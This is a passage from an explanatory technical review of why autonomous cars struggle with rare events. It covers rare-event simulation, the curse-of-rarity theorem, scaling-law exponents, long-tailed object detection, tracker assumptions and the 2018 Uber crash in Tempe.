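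In practice, most tests end up with tiny weights and a few with enormous ones. A tester who happens to draw none of the heavily weighted tests will get an estimate that is much too low, with no obvious sign of the error. Liu and Feng say this is why many such methods could handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

Splitting methods keep the traffic's probabilities unchanged and concentrate simulation on runs that come closer to a crash. A tester might simulate many encounters, keep those in which the time to collision falls below three seconds, and make several copies of each from that point with fresh random behaviour. The copies that fall below one second are copied again, and so on until some crash. If one run in 100 reaches the first level, one in 50 of those reaches the second, and one in 200 of those ends in contact, the crash probability is one in a million, but the tester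 never has to find an event rarer than one in 200 at any single step. The levels can be hard to choose. An encounter with a pedestrian whom the car never detects may not pass through any useful intermediate level, a problem that also affects extreme value theory.

### Traffic that becomes dangerous at selected moments

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to keep most of those 800 choices out of the weights. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so the test needs to change very little of the traffic.

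At each step, for every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make, their program multiplies its probability in real traffic by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test. If any vehicles score above a threshold, the program makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the one with the highest score. All the other vehicles behave normally, so their manoeuvres have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add nothing to the spread of the weights. In motorway simulations, the program adjusted fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

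The team tested two simulated driving programs over 400-metre stretches. For the first, ordinary simulation took 43.9 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, while the altered traffic took 87,400, about 500 times fewer. For the second, the altered traffic reduced the number of runs about 6,000-fold.

The program used simple driving models to estimate how the tested car would react. If the real car behaves very differently, the traffic will challenge it at the wrong moments. The crash-risk estimate stays unbiased because the mixture still includes some ordinary behaviour, but the method saves less testing.

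Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the hand-built scoring with a neural network that learns which vehicle to control, when, and what to make it do. It learns by reinforcement, trying manoeuvres and receiving rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, because nearly all of its experience was uneventful. The team therefore deleted every moment that could not soon lead to a crash and joined the remaining ones together. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes.

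For the full task, the reward depended on how precise the final estimate would be, so causing more crashes did not in itself raise the reward. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often per run as in ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the crash rate, mix of crash types and severity of impacts agreed with those from 234 million ordinary runs, which is good evidence that the correction works. The number of runs needed fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. For 25-kilometre trips, the factor was 940.

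The top of the paper's claimed range of 1,000 to 100,000 comes from test tracks. A Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving program, drove around two tracks while its software received virtual vehicles as though they were there. To reach the same precision, the estimates needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while Feng and colleagues calculate that ordinary traffic would require more than 20 million on each. Nobody could have driven that many runs, so the factor of 100,000 is based on a calculation, whereas the team checked the smaller factors in simulation.

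The estimates in all these tests are also fairly imprecise. An estimate accurate to within 30% could not show that a car was 20% safer than human drivers. Narrowing the margin to 10% would take about nine times as many runs, which is still far fewer than ordinary simulation would need.

The same Michigan group later applied the approach to a newer version of Autoware. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated about 3,500 laps of a test town and estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed unexpected faults. At one small roundabout, the car froze if another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position, and Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

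That makes the method useful for finding bugs, but the risk of a car this bad is easy to measure, because a hundred thousand miles of ordinary simulation would have included about 300 crashes. A commercial driverless taxi that crashes less often than people do would be a harder and more relevant test, and the group has not published such a test.

### Events that the model doesn't contain

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with estimates from ordinary driving in the same simulator. This does not establish that the simulator matches real roads. The 2021 traffic model was based on motorway driving in daylight on dry roads, and it contained only vehicles. The 2023 version covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road, roughly two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a scenario. Neither tested how rain or glare might affect the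 car's perception.

The group's newer simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covers much more, including pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and weather. Each kind of dangerous event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver may fail to brake when a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead is moving at least 5 metres a second slower. The simulator can find surprising failures by combining these events in ways nobody planned. But somebody has to define each kind of event first, so the simulator can't produce a ladder falling off a lorry unless a programmer has included falling ladders.

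More computing power can't correct for events missing from the model. Suppose a car crashes twice per million miles, once because of events in the model and once because of events missing from it. With more simulations, the estimate will settle at one crash per million miles and its margin of error will shrink, even though the true rate is two. DNV says its own method can give an upper limit on the failure rate with, say, 99.9% confidence, but only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event methods commonly rely on simplified random models, which can make the simulated interactions less realistic.

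Extreme value theory has a similar limit, even when the near misses come from real roads. It can only extrapolate from the kinds of encounter in its sample, so a month of summer recordings can't be used to estimate the risk of crashes on black ice.

Xiao and colleagues' claim therefore seems wrong for events that are merely rare. Statisticians can estimate the probability of an event that happens once in millions of runs, as long as their model can produce it. The claim is much stronger for events that nobody has thought to model, which are the ones that worry Koopman.

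### Checking simulated traffic against real crashes

When crash estimates depend on a simulator, researchers need to check that simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones, and in the same ways. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) made this check in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* for a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded both everyday traffic and crashes. They trained a neural network to imitate the drivers. It reproduced normal driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed far too often, because small errors matter most when vehicles are close together.

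The team added a second network that corrects dangerous moves, and a filter that lets a share of them through. They adjusted that share until the simulation had the right crash rate and mix of crash types, so agreement on those two measures is partly built in. The team also compared vehicle speeds, gaps, yielding behaviour, injury severity and post-encroachment times with real data. Agreement on these is more informative to the extent that nobody tuned the model to match them.

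Later work from Michigan has the same circularity. Liu, Yan and colleagues report 2.93 crashes per million miles in their simulated town, close to the 3.00 in real Michigan data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the current version of the test repeatedly adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the crash types match real statistics. Its companion paper, *Part II* (2026), shows that the simulated mix of crashes closely matches Ann Arbor's, but the team had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against.

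A better check is to build the model without crash statistics and see whether it predicts them. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) comes closer to this. It compares two ways of describing the randomness in how people drive. With a bell curve, which makes large deviations extremely unlikely, the simulated crash rate was consistently too low. With a heavier-tailed curve, it was in line with real crash rates for both human drivers and automated cars. The simulator is proprietary, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the result. The Leeds study also made its predictions without tuning the model to the five junctions, but 17 crashes are too few for a strong test.

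Even a perfect match on crashes would be weak evidence that a simulator predicts deaths accurately. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be roughly one death for every 270 crashes in the Michigan data. Leaving out the causes of half of all fatal crashes would lower the simulator's total crash rate by about 0.2%, less than a tenth of the gap between 2.93 and 3.00.

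## Why do learned models improve so slowly on rare events?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and very rare events hardly change that average. Checking a simulator by its total crash rate has a similar weakness.

### What happens in one training step

For each training example, the training software calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the error, and by how much. The resulting list is called a gradient. Because a single example is an unreliable guide, the software averages the gradients from a batch of, say, 1,000 examples, adjusts every number slightly in the average direction, and repeats the process with another batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

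Suppose one training example in a million shows a critical event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and the model trains on batches of 1,000 examples. About 999 batches in 1,000 will not contain the event, and in the remaining batch it will be one example among 1,000.

The other examples also add noise. Suppose one example in a million shows the critical event and pushes one of the network's numbers up by 1, while each ordinary example pushes that number up or down by 1 at random. After a million examples, the critical event has contributed a push of about 1. The random pushes mostly cancel, but their sum grows with the square root of the number of examples, so it is typically about 1,000 in one direction or the other. The two contributions only become similar in size after about a trillion examples, when each is about a million.

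### The curse of rarity theorem

Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the gradient for one of the network's numbers, and let $p$ be the probability that an example belongs to the critical events $B$. The theorem compares two ways of estimating the average gradient $\mu$ from the same $n$ examples:

$$\tilde{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbf{1}[X_i\in B]$$

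The first is the ordinary estimate. The second replaces the gradient of every normal example with zero. The theorem makes two assumptions:

$$E\big[Y\,\mathbf{1}[X\notin B]\big]=0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\big[Y^2\,\mathbf{1}[X\in B]\big]=p\,E[Y^2]$$

The first assumption is that the gradients of normal examples cancel out on average, which makes both estimates correct on average. The second is that gradients are typically about as large for critical examples as for normal ones. The variance of the second estimate is then

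$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{p\,E[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}\;\le\;\frac{p\,\big(E[Y^2]-\mu^2\big)}{n}=p\,\text{Var}(\tilde{\mu})$$

The ordinary estimate therefore has at least $1/p$ times the variance of the one that uses only critical events. For an event with a probability of $10^{-6}$, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity on a logarithmic scale, as $r=-\log_{10}p$. Their factor of $10^r$ is just $1/p$, so if an event becomes ten times less likely, the factor becomes only ten times larger.

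The first assumption, that normal examples cancel out, is most plausible late in training, once the model has learned ordinary driving. Before then, the model still learns a great deal from them. The second assumption is most plausible at the start, and Liu and Feng defend it on the grounds that the network's weights are then random, so it is about equally wrong about everything. Later, it will probably make larger errors in critical events. If the squared gradients for those events were 100 times as large as for normal ones, the factor would fall from a million to about 10,000, which is still a serious handicap. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly.

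The theorem measures how much normal data interferes with learning. It doesn't give the number of critical events a model needs to see. The second estimate doesn't supply any more of those events, and it requires someone to identify them first. Learning only from critical events worked well for the simulator in which Feng and colleagues trained a network to cause crashes, because the network could learn nothing about that task from uneventful traffic. But a car trained only on emergencies would never learn to drive normally.

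### Signal and noise in a heavy tail

A second argument leads to a similar result and extends it to a whole distribution of rare events. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) imagine a dataset in which 90% of examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, like a fork in the road where left and right both lead to the destination. Each recording shows only the answer the driver happened to choose. The other 10% of examples are of many rare types, each with a single correct answer.

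Even after the network has learned that both branches of the fork are fine, each new recording pushes it towards the branch in that recording. These pushes act like the random ones in the earlier example. Over $T$ training steps with one example each, a rare kind with probability $p$ provides a consistent signal of about $pT$. The noise grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but it spreads over the $d$ dimensions of the input, so only about $\sqrt{T/d}$ of it affects any one rare kind. The ratio of signal to noise is

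$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}$$

For the network to learn the rare kind reliably, this must be at least about 1, which gives

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

If $d$ is 1,000, a model needs about a billion examples to learn a one-in-a-million event, and 1,000 of them show the event. For a one-in-ten-million event, it needs 100 billion, and 10,000 of them show the event. The model therefore has to see the rarer event ten times as many times, and each occurrence takes ten times as many examples to appear on average.

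Whether the noise delays learning depends heavily on $d$. If $d$ were a million, the formula would require a million examples for the one-in-a-million event, about as many as it takes for the event to appear once, so the noise would add no delay. Camera images contain millions of values, but neighbouring pixels are so similar that the effective number of dimensions is much smaller, and it is hard to say how rare an event must be before the noise matters.

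To turn this into a learning curve, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare kinds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. If the network has learned all the kinds up to rank $i$, its remaining error $\varepsilon$ is the total probability of the rest, which is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$. The rarest kind it has learned therefore has a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$, and substituting this for $p$ gives

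$$T\propto\varepsilon^{-2\beta/(\beta-1)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon\propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$$

When $\beta$ is 2, the exponent is 1/4 and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. When $\beta$ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.1 and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much.

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, far simpler than the networks that drive cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper networks would do even worse. They also write of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which seems wrong for their own example. Each rare kind of event has one fixed answer, so a single recording contains all the information needed, and the limit comes from the training method.

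A bigger weakness is that the correct answer for each rare kind in this model is arbitrary, so learning one can't help with another. On real roads, a car that has learned to slow down for a child behind a van has probably learned something about a child behind a lorry. The argument therefore describes the worst case, in which the network has to learn every rare event separately.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They run Mobileye, and they end the essay by directing readers to the company's Meteor tool. That is a good reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

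### Is the exponent really below 0.1?

The essay supports its argument with the Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind language model. According to the essay, error under this law falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% would then take at least $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as much data.

The original paper has a different exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text, with the formula

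$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. The exponent for data is 0.28. An earlier paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave smaller exponents, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data.

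The two sets of exponents describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this part at 1.69 and fitted the loss above it. In their formula, increasing a very large model's training data from 140 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens cuts the total loss by only 7%, but the avoidable part by almost half. The exponent for the avoidable part is the relevant one because the essay's example is about reducing an error almost to zero.

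Hoffmann and colleagues' fit also has faults. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitting software had stopped too early, that rounding had biased the published numbers, and that the margins of error were implausibly narrow. But a separate fit to a different collection of text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gave an exponent of 0.353 for both data and model size, even further from 0.1.

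| Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as in the essay | 1,024 times | $10^{20}$ times |
| 0.28, Hoffmann and colleagues | 12 times | 14 million times |
| 0.353, fit to a different text collection | 7 times | 470,000 times |

If 0.28 is right, the essay therefore overstates the data needed for its hundredfold improvement by a factor of about seven trillion. But no taxi company could collect even the corrected amount, which is 14 million times as much data as it has now. The correction matters more for modest goals. A growing fleet could plausibly collect 12 times as much data and halve its avoidable error, but would struggle to collect 1,024 times as much.

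The higher exponent also fits the essay's theory fairly well. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula gives an exponent of 0.25 for $\beta=2$, which they describe as a moderate tail like that of natural language.

### Other explanations for slow learning

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, also start from a Zipf distribution but separate two causes of slow learning. One is coverage, since a model can't learn a pattern its data doesn't contain. If coverage is the only limit, the error falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, with the same exponent whether the model needs to see a pattern once or several times.

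The other cause is the training process. In their analysis, gradient descent learns common patterns disproportionately fast, even when no answers are ambiguous. The exponent for training steps is $(\beta-1)/(\beta b)$, where $b$ measures the strength of this effect. They estimated $b$ at 2.03 in experiments on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens. With that value, their formula is almost the same as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's, although the mechanism is different.

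| $\beta$ | Exponent when training is the limit | Data for a 100-fold cut | Exponent when coverage is the limit | Data for a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | $10^{8}$ times | 0.5 | $10^{4}$ times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | $10^{12}$ times | 0.33 | $10^{6}$ times |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | $10^{20}$ times | 0.2 | $10^{10}$ times |

If these theories are right, a perfect training method could at best double the exponent. That would be an enormous gain, but with a very heavy tail the model would still need ten billion times as much data just for the rare events to appear in it.

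Better training methods may help only with some tails. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studied a method that uses only the direction of each gradient, not its size. The method scaled better than plain gradient descent when the Zipf exponent was 1 or less, but worse when it was above 1, the range the other two theories cover.

A small exponent can also have causes other than a heavy tail. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponents of small language models from how quickly the correlation between tokens in the text fades with distance and how much extra context helps to predict the next token. The predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text. Engineers therefore can't tell how heavy the tail of driving events is just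 from how slowly a driving model improves.

### What happens when driving models get more data

Driving models improve along similar curves. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, found that the error in predicting movement fell as a power of the computing power used in training, with different exponents for Waymo's own car and for other vehicles. Adding a constant improved the fit, which suggests that the error may be approaching a floor. According to the report, confirming a power law for its distance-error measures would require testing a much wider range of computing power.

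A lower prediction error doesn't always mean better driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that error closely followed a power law as training data increased in open-loop tests, which compare a proposed path with a recording. But in closed-loop tests, where the model drives and the scene responds, more data did not keep improving the results indefinitely.

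*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) fitted separate curves for different manoeuvres. Most followed a power law, but the results for reversing were erratic because the test contained so few cases. The shortage of examples that makes rare events hard to learn also makes progress on them hard to measure.

### Detecting a stroller

The effect of rarity is easiest to see in perception, where researchers can count how many examples of each object a model has trained on. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained detectors on 18 object classes in the nuScenes dataset, where the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. They divided the classes into common ones with more than 50,000 labelled examples each, medium ones with 5,000 to 50,000, and rare ones, such as strollers and debris, with fewer than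 5,000.

The table uses results from an updated version of the paper. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, 2021 | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| IS-Fusion, 2024 | Lidar and cameras | 77.9 | 59.4 | 3.8 |
| FOMO-3D, 2025 | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
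| CCF, 2026 | Lidar and cameras | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| Ma and colleagues' best method | Lidar and cameras | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |
| The same method with perfect camera detections | Lidar and cameras | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

CenterPoint scored 0.1 for both children and strollers. Five years later, a detector that was strong on common objects still scored below 10 on rare ones. FOMO-3D and a method by Ma and colleagues, both designed for rare classes, did much better.

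CenterPoint could get these scores without failing to see nearly every child, because detectors most often confuse a rare object with the common one it resembles, such as a child with an adult. A car that misclassifies a child as an adult will still try to avoid her, although it may predict her movements badly. Ma and colleagues also stress that safety depends on tracking, prediction and planning as well as detection. These research detectors were trained on a public dataset, and a company with far more data may do much better.

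The last row of the table suggests that recognising rare objects is a bigger problem than locating them. Lidar usually finds the object, but even people struggle to recognise a stroller from a few lidar points. When perfect camera detections are used to identify each object, the rare-class score rises from 29.2 to 73.6.

Ma and colleagues improved recognition partly by using camera detectors that other researchers had trained on larger and more varied sets of ordinary images. Those detectors had learned about some of the rare objects without extra driving data. This kind of help is impossible in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model because its rare kinds have nothing in common with anything else.

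### Low average error, repeated failure

Most training minimises an average. If situation $k$ has probability $p_k$ and the model's error in it is $L_k$, the average and worst-case errors are

$$L_{\text{average}}=\sum_k p_k L_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{worst}}=\max_k L_k$$

Suppose a model has an error of 1 in ordinary driving and 1,000 in a situation that makes up one in a million examples. That situation adds only 0.001 to the average error. Reducing the error in ordinary driving by 0.2% would lower the average twice as much as eliminating the rare error.

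The average also treats scattered and repeated mistakes alike. One detector might miss a pedestrian in one random frame in a million and detect her again a tenth of a second later. Another might miss the same share of frames, but all of them in encounters with people carrying large mirrors, so it would miss such a person in every frame until the car hit them. Liu and Feng make a similar point about misclassified objects, where a single wrong frame may matter little but several in a row can be dangerous.

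Because the cars in a fleet share software, a failure in a rare situation would recur. If the situation came up once in a million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet it about four times a week, and the cars would probably make the same mistake each time.

Training could aim to reduce the worst-case error instead, but engineers would first have to divide driving into situations, and the rare ones are hard to list. There are also situations in which no driver could prevent a crash, such as when a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a moving car. Training that only reduced the worst-case error could focus entirely on such a situation.

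### What reweighting can repair

A common compromise is to give rare examples more weight in the average, or to show them to the model more often. This can remove much of the noise problem. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model with 1,000 dimensions, a one-in-ten-million event takes 100 billion examples to learn. Multiplying its gradients by 100 makes the signal 100 times as strong and cuts the examples needed by a factor of 10,000, to 10 million. The event appears only about once in that many examples, so more weight would not help.

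Reweighting can't make up for a lack of variety. If a dataset contains five pictures of strollers, showing each one 1,000 times may teach the model to recognise only those five pictures. One older method copied rare objects from nuScenes and pasted them into other scenes. Ma and colleagues report that this worked well for medium-frequency classes such as bicycles, but did little for the rarest ones, including strollers and debris. Liu and Feng say that existing rebalancing methods usually cope with imbalances of less than 1,000 to one, whereas those in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. The nuScenes result is consistent with that limit, since the dataset's imbalance is 1,670 to one.

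Extra weight can also cause false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a certain hazard, and a reweighted detector catches 99% of these hazards but also wrongly reports the hazard in 1% of scenes without it. The detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every real hazard, and braking for all of them would itself be dangerous.

In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off in prediction, where efforts to improve rare cases have often made common ones worse. Their method groups similar movements and concentrates on the difficult examples within each group. It reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by up to 28.8% compared with the best earlier methods, while staying competitive overall. However, these cases are still far more common than one-in-a-million events.

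Engineers have to find rare examples before they can reweight them. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can find them. Annotators spent eight months searching 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets for 90 rare classes of object and scene. In the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

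The team then tested how well existing image-search models could find the same things from a description or a few sample pictures. The best model had an average precision of 14.27%, where 100% would mean ranking every relevant image above every irrelevant one. It scored 59% for traffic cones but only 0.14% for cats. Searches for cows often returned road signs showing animals. Training another model on the labelled images raised its score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

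These tests involve searching an archive, so they don't show how often a car would overlook a cat. But Embacher and colleagues' annotators spent more than a minute on each image, and a company with billions of unlabelled images can't pay people to do that, so it has to rely on search software. If the software misses the rarest examples, they will remain a tiny share of the training data, however good the reweighting method is.

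Human drivers show that learning to handle rare events does not always require many examples. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, during which they may never see a child run into the road. They already know what children are like from experience outside the car.

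## What happens when road users appear or move in ways the system does not expect?

To avoid hitting a child, a driving system has to recognise her in a camera frame, connect that frame with earlier ones, work out how fast she is moving and forecast where she will be in two seconds. Engineers rely on the assumptions that road users continue to exist between frames, move smoothly, remain the same type of thing and don't appear from nowhere. Xiao and colleagues' third claim is that long-tail scenarios often violate such assumptions about time, along with others about shape and appearance.

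### Following one pedestrian from frame to frame

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines a forecast with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The simplified version below has fixed weights and follows a woman along a straight line at ten frames a second. All its settings are illustrative.

The tracker first predicts her new position $x^-$ from her last estimated position $x$ and velocity $v$, as though her velocity had not changed:

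$$x^- = x + v\,\Delta t$$

If she was at 4.00 metres and walking at 1.5 metres a second, the prediction for the next frame is 4.15 metres. The tracker then looks for a detection within a set distance of that point, called a gate, which here is half a metre. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian at $z = 4.19$ metres. This is inside the gate, so the tracker treats it as the same woman and updates both estimates:

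$$x = x^- + 0.5\,(z-x^-) = 4.17, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v + 0.2\,\frac{z-x^-}{\Delta t} = 1.58$$

When a detection matches no existing track, the tracker starts a tentative one, which the planner ignores until the track has matched detections in several frames. If a confirmed track gets no match, the tracker moves it forward at its last velocity for a few frames, then deletes it if there is still no match. These rules assume that the planner has time to wait for confirmation and that a missed road user will be detected again within a few frames.

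| Step | Rule in this example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Keep the last velocity | Road users move smoothly |
| Match | Accept a detection of the same type within half a metre | They don't jump or change type |
| Confirm | Wait for three detections | Real objects are visible for a while before they matter |
| Delete | Drop the track after five frames without a match | Someone unseen for half a second has gone |

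If the woman stops suddenly, a tracker with these weights still estimates her speed at 0.8 metres a second after two frames, and the estimate takes about half a second to fall almost to zero. Larger weights would shorten this delay but make the estimate more sensitive to detection errors. A 10-centimetre error in one detection changes the estimated speed by 0.2 metres a second with the present weight of 0.2, but would change it by 1 metre a second with a weight of 1.

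A more violent change can break the track. If a car hits the woman and throws her at 8 metres a second, she moves 80 centimetres between frames and lands outside the gate. The tracker starts a new track for her while moving the old one forward at walking pace. If the new track starts with a speed of zero, her next position will be outside its gate too, so the tracker may never confirm that anyone is there. Engineers can prevent this by widening the gate when an object's speed is uncertain, but in a crowd the tracker may then merge two people into one track.

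Occlusion can also make the tracker lose someone it has already detected. If the woman walks behind a parked van for a second, the tracker deletes her track after half a second. When she comes out, it treats her as a new object and waits for three detections again. Keeping hidden tracks for longer would fix this, but the car might then brake for someone who had walked away.

Neural networks with memory store lists of numbers that summarise earlier frames, shift them to allow for the car's own movement, and combine them with the new frame. In nearly all training recordings, a pedestrian is close to where she was in the previous frame, so a network can reduce its average error by relying on that pattern. Although it has no explicit gate, it therefore learns assumptions about movement much like those an engineer would write into a tracker.

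A network can also learn useful exceptions, such as that people who walk behind vans usually come out the other side. But it needs enough examples, and pedestrians flying over car roofs are too rare to affect its training much. Engineers can read and change a half-metre gate, but they would have to test the network to find out how large a jump it can follow.

### What a fraction of a second costs

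A car is travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) when a pedestrian emerges 15 metres ahead and stands still in its path. Assume that the car can only brake, not steer, and that it slows at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the brakes come on. If braking starts after a delay of $t$ seconds, the speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{13.4^2-2\times 7\times(15-13.4\,t)}$$

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Result |
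|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Stops about 2 m short |
| 0.3 s | 4.0 m | Hits her at about 11 mph |
| 0.6 s | 8.0 m | Hits her at about 20 mph |
| 1.0 s | 13.4 m | Hits her at about 28 mph |

The car has only 0.16 seconds to spare. If the camera takes ten frames a second and she emerges just after one, the third frame that shows her comes 0.3 seconds later. Waiting for three detections would therefore take nearly twice the time available, even without any delay in the computer or the brakes. A further 0.3 seconds of delay more than triples the energy of the impact.

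Braking after a single detection avoids the delay of waiting for confirmation, but it also makes the car brake for things that aren't there. Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second reports a phantom pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, or 36 times an hour. If each phantom were independent, requiring two detections in a row would reduce false alarms to one every 28 hours, and requiring three would reduce them to one in about three years of continuous driving. In practice, a reflection that causes one false detection will often cause another a tenth of a second later. If half of all phantoms lasted into each following frame, there would still be 18 false alarms an hour with two detections and nine with three, so the same delay would prevent far fewer of them.

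Unnecessary braking is dangerous too, because the driver behind may not stop in time. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a recall notice, covers 1,194 driving systems from Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors. Its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Liu and Feng describe the same dilemma in prediction, where a small error in forecasting a jaywalker's path can make the system raise a false alarm or fail to raise a needed one.

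### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected her, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

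| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
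| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Once it had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a history of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along her lane with the traffic. It did not predict in any of these cases that she would walk across the road.

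The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB says the design did not account for jaywalkers, because it assigned a goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. But the software could still extrapolate a pedestrian's path from their speed if it classified them consistently, so the missing goal seems to have mattered less than the changing labels and the discarded history.

Herzberg didn't move abruptly. Judging by the lane widths in NTSB's final report, she covered roughly 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, at a brisk walking pace. A constant-velocity filter that kept her tracking history could probably have predicted her path after a second of lidar data. The car was then about 80 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its own braking limits. The crash is therefore poor evidence that rare events violate assumptions about smooth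 motion. It did violate the assumption that an object's type stays the same, but only because the software kept reclassifying her.

Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times. Pedestrians were not especially rare there, since a one-day count after the crash found 66 on that stretch, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. The sequence of classifications was much more unusual. As Liu and Feng point out, a run of perception errors is far less likely than any single error, so engineers have even fewer examples to learn from.

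The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because its design did not permit full braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

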